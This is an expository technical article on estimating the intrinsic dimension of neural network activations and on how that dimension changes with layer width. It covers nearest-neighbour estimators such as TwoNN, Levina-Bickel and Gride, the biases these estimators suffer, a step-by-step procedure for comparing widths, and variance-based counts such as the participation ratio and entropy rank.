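# The intrinsic dimension of neural network activations and how it changes with width

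## What is the dimension of a set of activations, and what is width?

The intrinsic dimension of a set of neural network activations is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point in the set. It is usually far smaller than the number of neurons producing the activations. Researchers use it to describe how a network arranges its inputs internally, but they disagree about how it changes as a network gets wider. Extra neurons might add new directions of variation, or they might only repeat existing variation.

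### Layers, activations and width

An artificial neural network is a function made of successive steps called layers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer produces a useful output, such as the correct label for the object in the photograph.

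For one input, the activations of all the neurons in a layer form a list called the activation vector. If the layer had two neurons, you could plot that vector as a dot on a sheet of paper. With 4,096 neurons, the plot would need 4,096 axes, one per neuron, and 10,000 photographs would give 10,000 dots. The dimension of the activations is the dimension of the shape that these dots sample, so it depends on the inputs as well as the network. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimates about 19 dimensions in one middle layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, after fine-tuning on rendered views of 40 objects. For photographs from single categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, the estimates for networks of the same family peaked between 100 and 120.

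Width is the number of neurons in a layer. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image, and people usually measure their width in channels, one per filter. Each channel contributes one number per position, so the first pooling layer of VGG-16 outputs 802,816 numbers per image from 64 channels.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have two widths, so a claim about "the width of a transformer" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer, adding each layer's output to it. The first width is the number of entries in this vector, which is called the residual stream. The second is the larger hidden width to which a feed-forward layer inside each block expands the vector before projecting it back. *Measuring Layer-wise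 Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) measures the expanded vector just before it is projected back, whereas Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured the residual stream at the last token of each of 10,000 prompts.

### The manifold hypothesis

The usual explanation for why a layer with thousands of neurons would vary in only a few ways starts with the data. A colour image of the size that VGG-16 accepts contains 150,528 numbers, and almost every way of choosing them produces something that looks like static. Photographs of a mug occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Turning the mug, moving the lamp or stepping back gives a different point in that part, and a few such changes account for most of the differences between the photographs.

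A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, as a curve looks like a line and the surface of a ball looks like a plane. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real datasets lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Many researchers think this partly explains the success of deep learning, since learning in 150,528 unconstrained dimensions ought to require an impossible amount of data.

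The validity of the manifold hypothesis is still debated, and the hypothesis has more than one version. Schulte and Rügamer discuss evidence from Brown and colleagues (2023) that common image datasets look more like a union of separate manifolds, roughly one per class, each with its own dimension. We also shouldn't expect a network to preserve every coordinate of its data. Maiorca (2026) observes in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that an image classifier has to become insensitive to lighting and pose while still separating cats from vehicles. Some of the coordinates that describe the photographs may be gone by the last layers.

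### One curve, three dimensions

Put the mug on a turntable, photograph it through one full turn, and record the activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons. Small changes of angle produce small changes of activation, and after a full turn the picture is back where it began. The activation vectors therefore trace a closed curve in 1,000-dimensional space. (Assume that the curve never crosses itself.)

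Three different numbers describe the dimension of this curve. The ambient dimension is 1,000 because the layer has 1,000 neurons, whatever the curve's shape. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle of the turntable locates any point on the curve. The linear dimension is the number of straight directions needed to contain the curve, which depends on how the curve bends. A flat circle needs two. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) uses the same example for brain recordings, where a ring that warps out of its plane takes up three or more directions, although a single angle still locates every point on it.

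*Kernel approximation on algebraic varieties* (2021) describes an extreme case, the trigonometric moment curve, which uses every direction available. In 1,000-dimensional space, the point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ, cos 2θ, and so on up to cos 500θ, then sin θ, sin 2θ, up to sin 500θ. If θ is spread evenly around the circle, these coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so capturing 90% of the variance takes 900 directions. The curve lies on a sphere of radius 22.4 but is about 40,600 units long, roughly 290 times the length of the sphere's equator.

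Researchers usually count the directions that hold most of a set's variance, because even slight noise would raise the number needed to contain the set exactly to the full width. *Conditional regression for the Nonlinear Single-Variable Model* (2024) calls this count the effective linear dimension of a curve. It depends heavily on how much of the variance the directions must hold. For example, if we divide the two coordinates of frequency k in the moment curve by k, which shrinks the high-frequency coordinates most, containing the curve exactly still takes 1,000 directions, but 12 now hold 90% of the variance.

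| Closed curve in a layer of 1,000 neurons | Ambient dimension | Directions that contain it | Directions for 90% of variance | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Moment curve | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1 |
| Moment curve with damped wiggles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 1 |

Trained networks contain curves like this. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, with six directions holding 95% of their variance. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1 (the count), and its linear dimension is about 6. They explain this use of a few directions as a compromise between giving each count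 its own direction, which would waste space, and placing all 150 counts along a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. The averaging isolates one variable, while the full residual stream carries much other information.

The gap can be just as wide for a whole layer. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 neurons, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 directions to capture 90% of the variance but estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18. To check whether curvature was responsible, they generated artificial points with the same variances and correlations as the activations but no other structure. The estimated intrinsic dimension of those points was two orders of magnitude higher.

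A network can create this kind of bending with a single ReLU. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) illustrates this with three points on a straight line, (2, −1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 2). The ReLU maps them to (2, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), which no straight line passes through. The linear dimension rises from 1 to 2, although the line itself now has corners but is still one-dimensional.

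Adding coordinates can raise the ambient dimension without changing anything else. A surface in three-dimensional space can be placed in a 3,000-dimensional space without altering any distance on it, and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) points out that its dimension should then be about as easy to estimate as before. A wider layer could in principle keep the narrower layer's shape unchanged in this way. It could also bend the shape into the new directions, or keep variation that the narrower layer had discarded. The intrinsic dimension rises only in the last case.

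Papers use these names inconsistently. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the linear dimension the "embedding" dimension, but Ansuini and colleagues use "embedding dimension" for the number of units in the layer, which is the ambient dimension. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* uses "intrinsic dimensionality" for a count of straight directions, which is a linear measure.

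### Dimension at a point

"The number of coordinates needed" is a fine description of a curve that someone has written down. For a cloud of activations nobody has the formula, and one needs a definition in terms of where the points fall. The pointwise dimension supplies it. Draw a ball of radius r around a point x, and write μ(B(x, r)) for the probability that a randomly drawn activation vector lands inside. Then

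d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r shrinks to 0.

Dimension determines how fast the probability inside a small ball grows with its radius. Doubling the radius doubles the probability on a line and quadruples it on a disc. *On the Estimation of Pointwise Dimension* (Hidaka and Kashyap, 2013) works through the cases of an interval and a square, and a disc behaves like the square. For points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, a small ball of radius r around an interior point has probability r², and log r² divided by log r is exactly 2. For an interval of length 1, the probability is 2r and the ratio tends to 1, but slowly. It is only 0.90 at r = 0.001 because of the constant factor 2. The limit of the ratio as r shrinks need not be a whole number, and it can differ from place to place, which suits a union of manifolds with different dimensions.

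A finite set of equally likely points has dimension 0. Once the ball is small enough to contain only x, its probability stays at one over the number of points, so the top of the fraction is fixed while the bottom goes to minus infinity. Schulte and Rügamer point out that, strictly speaking, the set of vectors a language model can produce in any layer also has dimension 0, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts.

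Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because one can always draw a single curve through any finite set of points and call the set one-dimensional. An estimate describes the dimension of the underlying region from which the points came, and making one requires an assumption about how sharply that region may bend. For language models, even the region is an idealisation, a smooth shape that the countable set of vectors is supposed to approximate.

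Every practical estimate uses balls of some finite size, and the size can change the answer. On the undamped moment curve, a ball of radius 1 holds a short piece of arc, and the probability of a point falling inside it grows in proportion to the radius, which correctly gives a dimension of 1. A ball of radius 29 still holds less than 0.2% of the curve, but a ball of radius 35 holds all of it, because nearly all pairs of points are about 32 apart. The growth rate between those last two radii gives a dimension of about 34. Several estimators use different neighbourhood scales or different properties of the cloud, and they often disagree.

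### Three ways to study width

The most direct experiment is to train a family of networks in which all layers widen together. Developers enlarge models in a similar way, so this experiment can show how dimension changes as models grow in practice. It cannot isolate the effect of one layer's width, because that layer also receives a wider input. Wider networks also tend to perform better, so a change in dimension may come from the better solution rather than from the larger space available to the activations.

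Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained a grid of this kind on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one to five hidden layers of 50, 100, 200 or 400 neurons. But their "intrinsic dimension" counts parameters. It is the smallest number of random directions in weight space within which training still reaches 90% of the baseline performance, about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights. This number is a property of the set of good solutions, and Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, formalise it as a generalised co-dimension. It stays nearly constant across widths, but that is no evidence about activations.

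*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which changes one layer of a six-layer network on MNIST and holds the rest fixed.

 

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* narrows the third hidden layer from 100 neurons to 10 in steps of ten, keeps the other hidden layers at 100, and reports a dimension estimate for each layer on the same 2,048 inputs. Any systematic difference between the trained networks therefore comes from changing that one layer. This control makes the setup less realistic. The third layer still receives only 100 numbers from the layer before it, which limits what additional neurons could pick up. Narrowing the layer from 100 neurons also tests the effect of a bottleneck, which leaves open what happens when a layer already has neurons to spare.

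Comparing published models takes the least compute because it requires no training. Ansuini and colleagues did this for 14 image classifiers whose last hidden layers have between 512 and 4,096 neurons. Their estimates of that layer's dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. AlexNet's layer is twice as wide, but ResNet-152 is also far deeper and much more accurate, so width may not explain the difference. Within the ResNet family, the last hidden layer grows from 512 to 2,048 neurons exactly where the depth goes from 34 to 50 layers, and the estimates are lower in the wider models. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it can rule out a crude law, such as dimension growing in proportion to width.

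Published models are more informative when they have the same width. The three language models that Schulte and Rügamer examined, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, all have a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates in every layer. The estimated dimension still rises through the early layers of each model and falls somewhat in later ones, so the ambient dimension cannot cause that pattern.

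## How do distances between neighbours give a dimension?

The definition of pointwise dimension uses ever-smaller balls, which a finite sample cannot fill. Instead, one can compare two balls around the same activation vector, such as one that reaches its nearest neighbour and one that reaches its second nearest. TwoNN, the Levina-Bickel maximum-likelihood estimator and Gride all estimate dimension from such comparisons, and most published estimates for neural networks come from one of the three.

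### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN. For each point, the method measures the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, then computes the ratio m = r₂/r₁, which is never below 1. It assumes that the density of points is constant around each point, out to the second neighbour, but that density can have any value and can differ between distant parts of the dataset.

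Suppose that the second neighbour of some point lies at distance r₂. Exactly one other point, the nearest neighbour, lies closer than that. Because the density is constant, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio m exceeds a number x exactly when the nearest neighbour falls inside the smaller ball of radius r₂/x. In d dimensions, volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power d, so the smaller ball fills a fraction x^(−d) of the larger one. Therefore

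P(m > x) = x^(−d), for x ≥ 1.

The probability that a point's second neighbour is more than twice as far away as its first depends only on the dimension d, not on the density of the points. On a flat sheet (d = 2), this happens for one point in four. In ten dimensions, it happens for one point in 1,024.

Taking logarithms gives P(ln m > t) = e^(−dt), which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average of ln m over the dataset therefore estimates 1/d, and for n points the estimate of the dimension is

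d̂ = n / (ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln mₙ).

Maximum likelihood gives the same formula. A single ratio m has probability density d·m^(−d−1), so the log-likelihood of n independent ratios is n ln d minus (d + 1) times the sum of their natural logarithms. Its derivative with respect to d is zero at the value above.

For example, if five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.02 and 1.30, their logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.020 and 0.262. These add up to 0.609, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.609, or about 8.2. Five points are far too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 16.8. The formula's estimate is also slightly too high on average. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) corrects this by replacing n with n − 1, which gives 6.6 here. With 10,000 points, the correction is negligible and the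 standard error is about 1% of the estimate.

That standard error assumes the ratios are independent, but they aren't quite, because two nearby points can share neighbours. Restricting the calculation to non-overlapping groups of three points makes the ratios strictly independent, though Ansuini and colleagues note that this hardly changes the estimate in practice.

The original version of TwoNN fits a line instead of averaging logarithms. If F is the fraction of ratios no larger than m, then 1 − F should equal m^(−d), so plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln m should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues leave the largest 10% of ratios out of the fit because a few isolated points with huge ratios can tilt the line. In a heavy-tailed dataset of 2,500 points with true dimension 20, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth. For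 evenly spread points in 14 dimensions, leaving out the largest tenth only changed the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91.

This trimming is safe only in the line fit, where the remaining points keep their ranks from the full dataset. Deleting the largest tenth of the ratios before applying the averaging formula would raise the estimate by about a third, even on ideal data, because those ratios contribute a quarter or more of the sum.

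A single point on the line gives a rough estimate of d. Half of the ratios lie below the median, so d is about ln 2 divided by the logarithm of the median ratio. This form also appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). The median of the five ratios above is 1.10, which gives an estimate of 7.3.

### Why high estimates are fragile

It follows that the median ratio in d dimensions is 2^(1/d). This approaches 1 quickly as d rises, so at high d, large differences in dimension correspond to tiny differences in the ratio. The last column below shows what happens if something other than dimension, such as a slight change in density, makes the median ratio 0.003 too large.

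| True dimension | Median ratio | Estimate if the median ratio is 0.003 too large |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.149 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.035 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 1.007 | 70 |

More data reduces the random error but doesn't remove this kind of shift. TwoNN's standard error is about 1/√n of the estimate at every dimension, so an estimate of 70 from 10,000 points would have a narrow interval of roughly 69 to 71 even if the true dimension were 100.

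### Using more than two neighbours

TwoNN descends from an older estimator that uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, applied maximum likelihood to the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours. Write T_j for the distance to the j-th neighbour. If the density is constant out to the k-th neighbour, the k − 1 nearer points are scattered evenly through the ball of radius T_k, and the values ln(T_k/T_j), taken in random order, are independent exponential variables with mean 1/d. The estimate at one point is the inverse of their average:

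d̂_k(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(T_k/T_j) ]^(−1), where j runs from 1 to k − 1.

With k = 2 the sum has one term and the estimate is 1/ln m, so the maximum-likelihood estimator is the same as TwoNN except in how it combines the points. Levina and Bickel average the estimates from the individual points. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out in a comment on the paper that maximizing the likelihood means averaging the inverses and then inverting the result. At k = 2, averaging 1/ln m over the five ratios above gives 18.2 instead of 8.2, and more than half of the total comes from the single ratio of 1.02. At the values Levina and Bickel recommend, k = 10 to 20, the upward bias is only 6% to 12%, and dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes it. Anyone comparing maximum-likelihood estimates from two papers still has to check which average each paper used.

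Using more neighbours makes the estimate at each point precise enough to map how dimension varies across a dataset. With k neighbours and a true dimension of d, the standard deviation of the estimate is about d/√(k − 3), or 24% of d at k = 20. But the density has to stay constant over a larger region, and the neighbourhoods of different points overlap more.

Gride (the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) reaches out to distant neighbours but uses only two distances per point. It takes the ratio of the distance to the 2k-th neighbour to the distance to the k-th. A ball that reaches the 2k-th neighbour holds about twice as many points as one that reaches the k-th, so it should have about twice the volume, and its radius should be larger by a factor of about 2^(1/d). Under the constant-density assumption, the ratio g has the probability density

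f(g) = d · (g^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) · g^((2k−1)d+1)),

where B is the beta function, a normalising constant here. Setting k = 1 reduces this to d·g^(−d−1), the density behind TwoNN. The median of g is exactly 2^(1/d) for every k, but the ratios cluster more tightly around it as k grows. There is no closed formula for the best d when k is above 1. The likelihood has a single peak, however, so a computer finds it easily.

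Raising k enlarges the neighbourhoods while keeping every point in the sample, so Gride's main use is to show how the estimated dimension changes with neighbourhood scale. The general version can compare the distances to any two neighbours. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) tested several choices on 50,000 points from a noisy two-dimensional cloud. Making the outer neighbour's rank twice the inner one's worked best, because the estimates settled near 2 at smaller distances than when it was 20 or 50 times the inner one's.

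### High dimension and boundaries

All three estimators need balls small enough for the density to be constant inside them, and in high dimensions no realistic sample has enough points for balls that small. Halving the distances between neighbours takes about 2^d times as many points, which is 32 times as many at d = 5 and about a million times as many at d = 20.

If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre typically lies at a distance of 0.18 in 5 dimensions, 0.65 in 20 and 0.92 in 100. In 20 dimensions, 88% of the volume lies within 0.1 of the surface, so hardly any points are near the centre. When a neighbourhood extends past the surface, it gains fewer points as it grows than it would if the points continued beyond the surface. The second neighbour is then farther away than the formula implies, so the estimated dimension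 is too low.

Papers disagree about how boundaries affect the estimates. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, found that the estimators put the dimension of a filled cube too low, which they attribute to its faces and corners. Facco and colleagues found that TwoNN overestimates the dimension of cubes and bell-shaped Gaussian clouds, which they also attribute to sharp boundaries. The geometry favours underestimation, at least for evenly filled shapes. But boundaries can't be the whole explanation, because Levina and Bickel found the same downward bias on the surfaces of spheres, which have no edges. Removing edge points from other datasets barely reduced the bias, and they concluded that having too few points for the dimension was the larger problem.

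### Noise, curvature and the choice of scale

Noise has the opposite effect, which is strongest at short distances. Denti and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space. The spiral's true dimension is 1, because a single number locates each point on it, but they added random noise to all three coordinates. They then ran TwoNN on the full sample and on random fractions of it, and ran Gride at increasing scales.

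| Estimator | Points kept | Neighbours compared | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5,000 | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN | 50 | 1st and 2nd | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN | 5 | 1st and 2nd | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| Gride | 5,000 | 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| Gride | 5,000 | 250th and 500th | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| Gride | 5,000 | 750th and 1,500th | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

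The nearest neighbours of each point are scattered through the noise around the spiral, which is three-dimensional at that scale. Denti and colleagues present the last row as a success for Gride, but their own tests weaken that evidence. On filled cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions, the estimates always fell towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grew to include most of the data, so we should expect a value of 1 at a very large scale whatever the true dimension. The intervals in the table are also too narrow to trust, because neighbourhoods of 1,500 points out of 5,000 overlap heavily.

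The noisy two-dimensional cloud is a better demonstration, because its true dimension differs from the value that estimates collapse to. Gride estimated a dimension of 2.85 when the distances between neighbours were about as large as the noise. At larger distances, the estimate levelled off at about 2.

This kind of level stretch, or plateau, is the usual evidence that an estimate reflects the data rather than an accident of sampling. Facco and colleagues look for it by running TwoNN on ever smaller random subsets, whose points lie farther apart. They tested 50,000 points on a flat plane with faint noise in 20 other directions. Subsets of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension, 2. Larger subsets gave higher estimates because their points were close enough together for the noise to affect the result. Collecting more data can therefore move TwoNN's estimate away from the dimension a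 researcher wants to measure.

A trained network usually gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so "noise" in a layer mostly means real variation that is small and spread over many directions, such as the effect of grain in a photograph. An estimate based on close neighbours will include this variation, and one based on more distant neighbours may not. Either can be right, because whether the variation should count towards the dimension depends on what the estimate is for.

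At long range, curvature and changes in density can distort the estimate. The standard example of curvature is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. With 2,500 points, TwoNN estimates its dimension as 2.01, because each point's two nearest neighbours lie on the same turn of the sheet. If a neighbourhood is wider than the gap between turns, it includes points from the next turn, and the roll begins to look three-dimensional. Changes in density cause similar errors when a neighbourhood spans both a crowded region and a sparse one.

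Real images are harder than synthetic shapes, even when few things vary. In one common test set of pictures of an artificial face, three things vary, the direction of the light and two angles of the head. Levina and Bickel's estimate was 4.3, and TwoNN levelled off at 3.5. For a video of a hand rotating along a single path, the intrinsic dimension should be about 1, because one coordinate locates a frame on the path. Levina and Bickel obtained 3.1, which they call reasonable because several basic images (front, back and profile) are needed to represent the poses, but that argument is about linear dimension. Camera noise or the small sample of 481 frames may explain why the estimate is above 1. An older method, the correlation dimension, gave either 3.9 or 19.7 for the same video, depending on the range of distances used.

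### How accurate are the estimates when the answer is known?

Sharma and Kaplan ran TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on synthetic data with 2 to 128 dimensions, using filled cubes and tori, which are products of circles and have no edges. They conclude that the method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and less reliable above that, where it usually underestimates the dimension. Ansuini and colleagues also put the limit for TwoNN at about 20 dimensions and treat their own estimates above 20 as lower bounds.

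The estimates can be too high, so they are not strict lower bounds. On the tori, they stayed reasonably accurate even near 100 dimensions and were often too high. Sharma and Kaplan attribute the overestimates to curvature, which brings points closer together than they would be in flat space. The estimates also didn't always move steadily in one direction as the sample grew. A high estimate for an unknown shape is probably too low, but no fixed correction will make it accurate.

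Sharma and Kaplan also tested TwoNN on networks trained to imitate a randomly generated function of a few inputs. They applied it to 12,000 activation vectors from the last hidden layer, and the estimated dimension was 2.98 for a function of three inputs and 5.31 for one of six. This is closer to real use than testing on a cube, but the right answer is less certain because a random function may hardly depend on some of its inputs.

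Schulte and Rügamer tested higher dimensions, of the size that matters for current models. For each true dimension, they drew 20 datasets of 5,000 points spread evenly through a ball. Both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours gave values that were too low, and the shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension rose. Using other numbers of neighbours did not fix this. A high-dimensional ball is a severe test for nearest-neighbour methods because so much of it lies near its surface, and a set of activations might have a shape that makes its dimension easier to estimate. But nobody knows that shape in advance, and Schulte and Rügamer were concerned with estimates that rise from layer to layer even though, as they prove, the true dimension cannot.

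The number of neurons affects the error in the estimate much less than the intrinsic dimension does. Schulte and Rügamer also placed balls of dimension 50 in spaces with more and more coordinates, and the estimates stayed too low but barely changed. Ansuini and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they embedded data of known dimension in 100,000 coordinates, as expected, since the method uses only distances. A difference in estimated dimension between a narrow layer and a wide one is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of the wide layer having more neurons. It could still come from any change in how the activations are arranged, including changes in density or in weak variation that leave the intrinsic dimension the same.

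Binnie and colleagues urge practitioners to try recent estimators instead of relying on the ones they know. No estimator is best on all data. In Facco and colleagues' comparison, DANCo, which uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances, did slightly better than TwoNN on shapes with sharp boundaries. But on the heavy-tailed data with 20 dimensions, DANCo gave about 13, while TwoNN gave about 22.

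### A procedure for comparing widths

Comparing a narrow network with a wide one takes more care than making a single estimate, because any other difference between the two measurements can be mistaken for an effect of width. The following steps draw on the methods and failures above.

1. Decide which set of points the dimension should describe, and use the same inputs for every network. Take one activation vector per input, from the same layer and the same stage of the calculation (before or after the nonlinear function, for instance). In a language model, also fix the token position. Sharma and Kaplan took the last token of 10,000 separate texts from the small version of the language model GPT-2 and estimated more than 90 dimensions in its final layer. For the 1,024 tokens of one continuous passage they estimated about 7. Both numbers may be sound, but they describe different sets of points.

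2. Remove duplicate inputs, and then look for activation vectors that coincide or nearly coincide. If two vectors are identical, r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Near-duplicates do more harm because the calculation runs without complaint. In 20 dimensions ln m averages 0.05, but a point whose near-copy is 1,000 times closer than its second neighbour contributes 6.9, as much as 138 ordinary points. If 1% of the sample consists of such points, the averaging formula gives 8.4 instead of 20. (The line fit, which drops the top tenth of ratios, largely escapes this.) Text is especially prone to the problem because words repeat. If a narrow layer maps distinct inputs to the same vector, report how many, since deleting them silently would hide an effect of width.

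3. Use the same number of points for every network, because the estimate depends on how densely they sample the shape. Several thousand is usual. Use the same distance as well. Multiplying all activations by ten changes nothing, but rescaling individual neurons changes which points are neighbours. For 9,512 simulated shapes of a small RNA molecule, Facco and colleagues obtained about 9.5 with one reasonable definition of distance and 8.5 with another.

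4. Estimate the dimension by TwoNN on the full sample, then on random halves, quarters and eighths, averaging over the parts at each size. Ansuini and colleagues found stable values across subsets for a trained VGG-16. For their artificial Gaussian version of its activations, the estimate kept growing with the sample, a sign that it had not settled on anything. For 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, Facco and colleagues read off a dimension of 13.4 from a plateau at 300 to 500 points, because the full sample gave a higher figure that they attribute to noise.

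5. Run Gride on the full sample at k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which reaches the 64th neighbour, as Schulte and Rügamer did for language models. Report the whole curve. If a wide layer has a higher estimate at k = 1 only, it has probably gained weak, fine-grained variation. A difference that persists across scales is better evidence of a new direction of substantial size.

6. Generate synthetic data of known dimension with the same number of points and the same number of coordinates as the activations, and run the same code on it. Use at least two shapes, such as a filled ball and a torus, and add weak noise in the remaining directions, because a clean shape placed in a wider space only checks the software. Levina and Bickel warn that this kind of calibration does not solve the problem of bias, since the bias depends on the shape of the data as well as its dimension. It can still give a range.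 If the activations yield an estimate of 60, find which true dimensions yield 60 for each shape, and treat the spread between them as a minimum for the uncertainty.

7. Train several networks at each width from different random starting weights, and repeat the measurement on fresh samples of inputs. The confidence interval from the formula covers neither source of variation. With 10,000 points it is about 2% either way, so a difference of 5% between two widths would look decisive even if two networks of the same width differed by as much.

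## How do variance-based measures count the directions in use?

Variance-based measures estimate the linear dimension of a set of activation vectors by counting the directions along which the whole set spreads. Unlike neighbour-based estimators, which describe the set locally, they need no choice of neighbourhood scale. They are also quick to compute. But there are several such measures, and their values can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same data and grow at different rates as a layer gets wider.

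### The spectrum of a layer

The covariance matrix of a layer with D neurons is a D × D table computed from the layer's activations on P inputs, after subtracting each neuron's average from its activations. The entry in row i, column j is the product of neuron i's and neuron j's centred values, summed over all inputs and divided by P − 1. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons. The other entries, the covariances, measure how strongly two neurons' activations rise and fall together.

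Suppose two neurons each have variance 5 and their covariance is 3. Because they tend to rise together, the cloud of activations is longest in the direction where both increase equally. The variance is 8 along that direction and 2 along the perpendicular one. These are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

A layer of D neurons has D perpendicular directions of this kind, called principal components. Each has an eigenvalue λ equal to the variance along it, and the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is called the spectrum. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the neurons (8 + 2 = 5 + 5). Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix (64 + 4 = 25 + 25 + 9 + 9).

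### Three ways to count

Write p for an eigenvalue's share of the total variance. The three common measures are:

- the PCA threshold (PCA stands for principal component analysis), which is the smallest number of components whose shares add up to a chosen fraction, such as 90%;
- the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², which equals 1 / Σp²;
- the entropy rank, exp(−Σ p ln p).

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and the entropy rank are both exactly n. When the eigenvalues are unequal, a weak direction adds less than 1 to the count. The participation ratio is the inverse of the probability that two small portions of the total variance, picked at random, lie along the same component. That probability is Σp², where p is each component's share of the total variance.

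A layer with eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, for example, has a total variance of 16. The first three components hold 87.5% of the variance and the first four hold 93.75%, so the 90% threshold gives 4. The squared eigenvalues add up to 86, so the participation ratio is 16²/86, or 2.98. The eigenvalues' shares of the variance are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which have an entropy of 1.30, so the entropy rank is e^1.30, or 3.67.

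| Eigenvalues | Directions for 90% of variance | Entropy rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.67 | 2.98 |
| The same, plus ten of 0.1 | 5 | 4.87 | 3.36 |
| 80, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.21 |

Adding ten faint directions raises the entropy rank by a third but the participation ratio by only 13%, because the participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, which makes small shares negligible. For the same reason, the participation ratio is never larger than the entropy rank. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, call the participation ratio "hard rank" and the entropy rank "soft rank".

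The differences are much larger in real layers. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports several counts for one set of 16,000 vectors with 2,496 coordinates each. It took 1,131 directions to hold 90% of the variance and 2,099 to hold 99%, while the participation ratio was 398. A fourth measure, the stable rank, was about 40. (The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.)

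The term "effective rank" is especially easy to misread. It often means the entropy rank defined above, but Roy and Vetterli's original 2007 definition uses the singular values of the data matrix, and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) follows it. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, so the five eigenvalues above give 4.59 instead of 3.67.

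### One spectrum, several scaling laws

In many trained networks the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k^(−a). A larger exponent a means the first few directions hold more of the variance. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports power-law spectra in language models.

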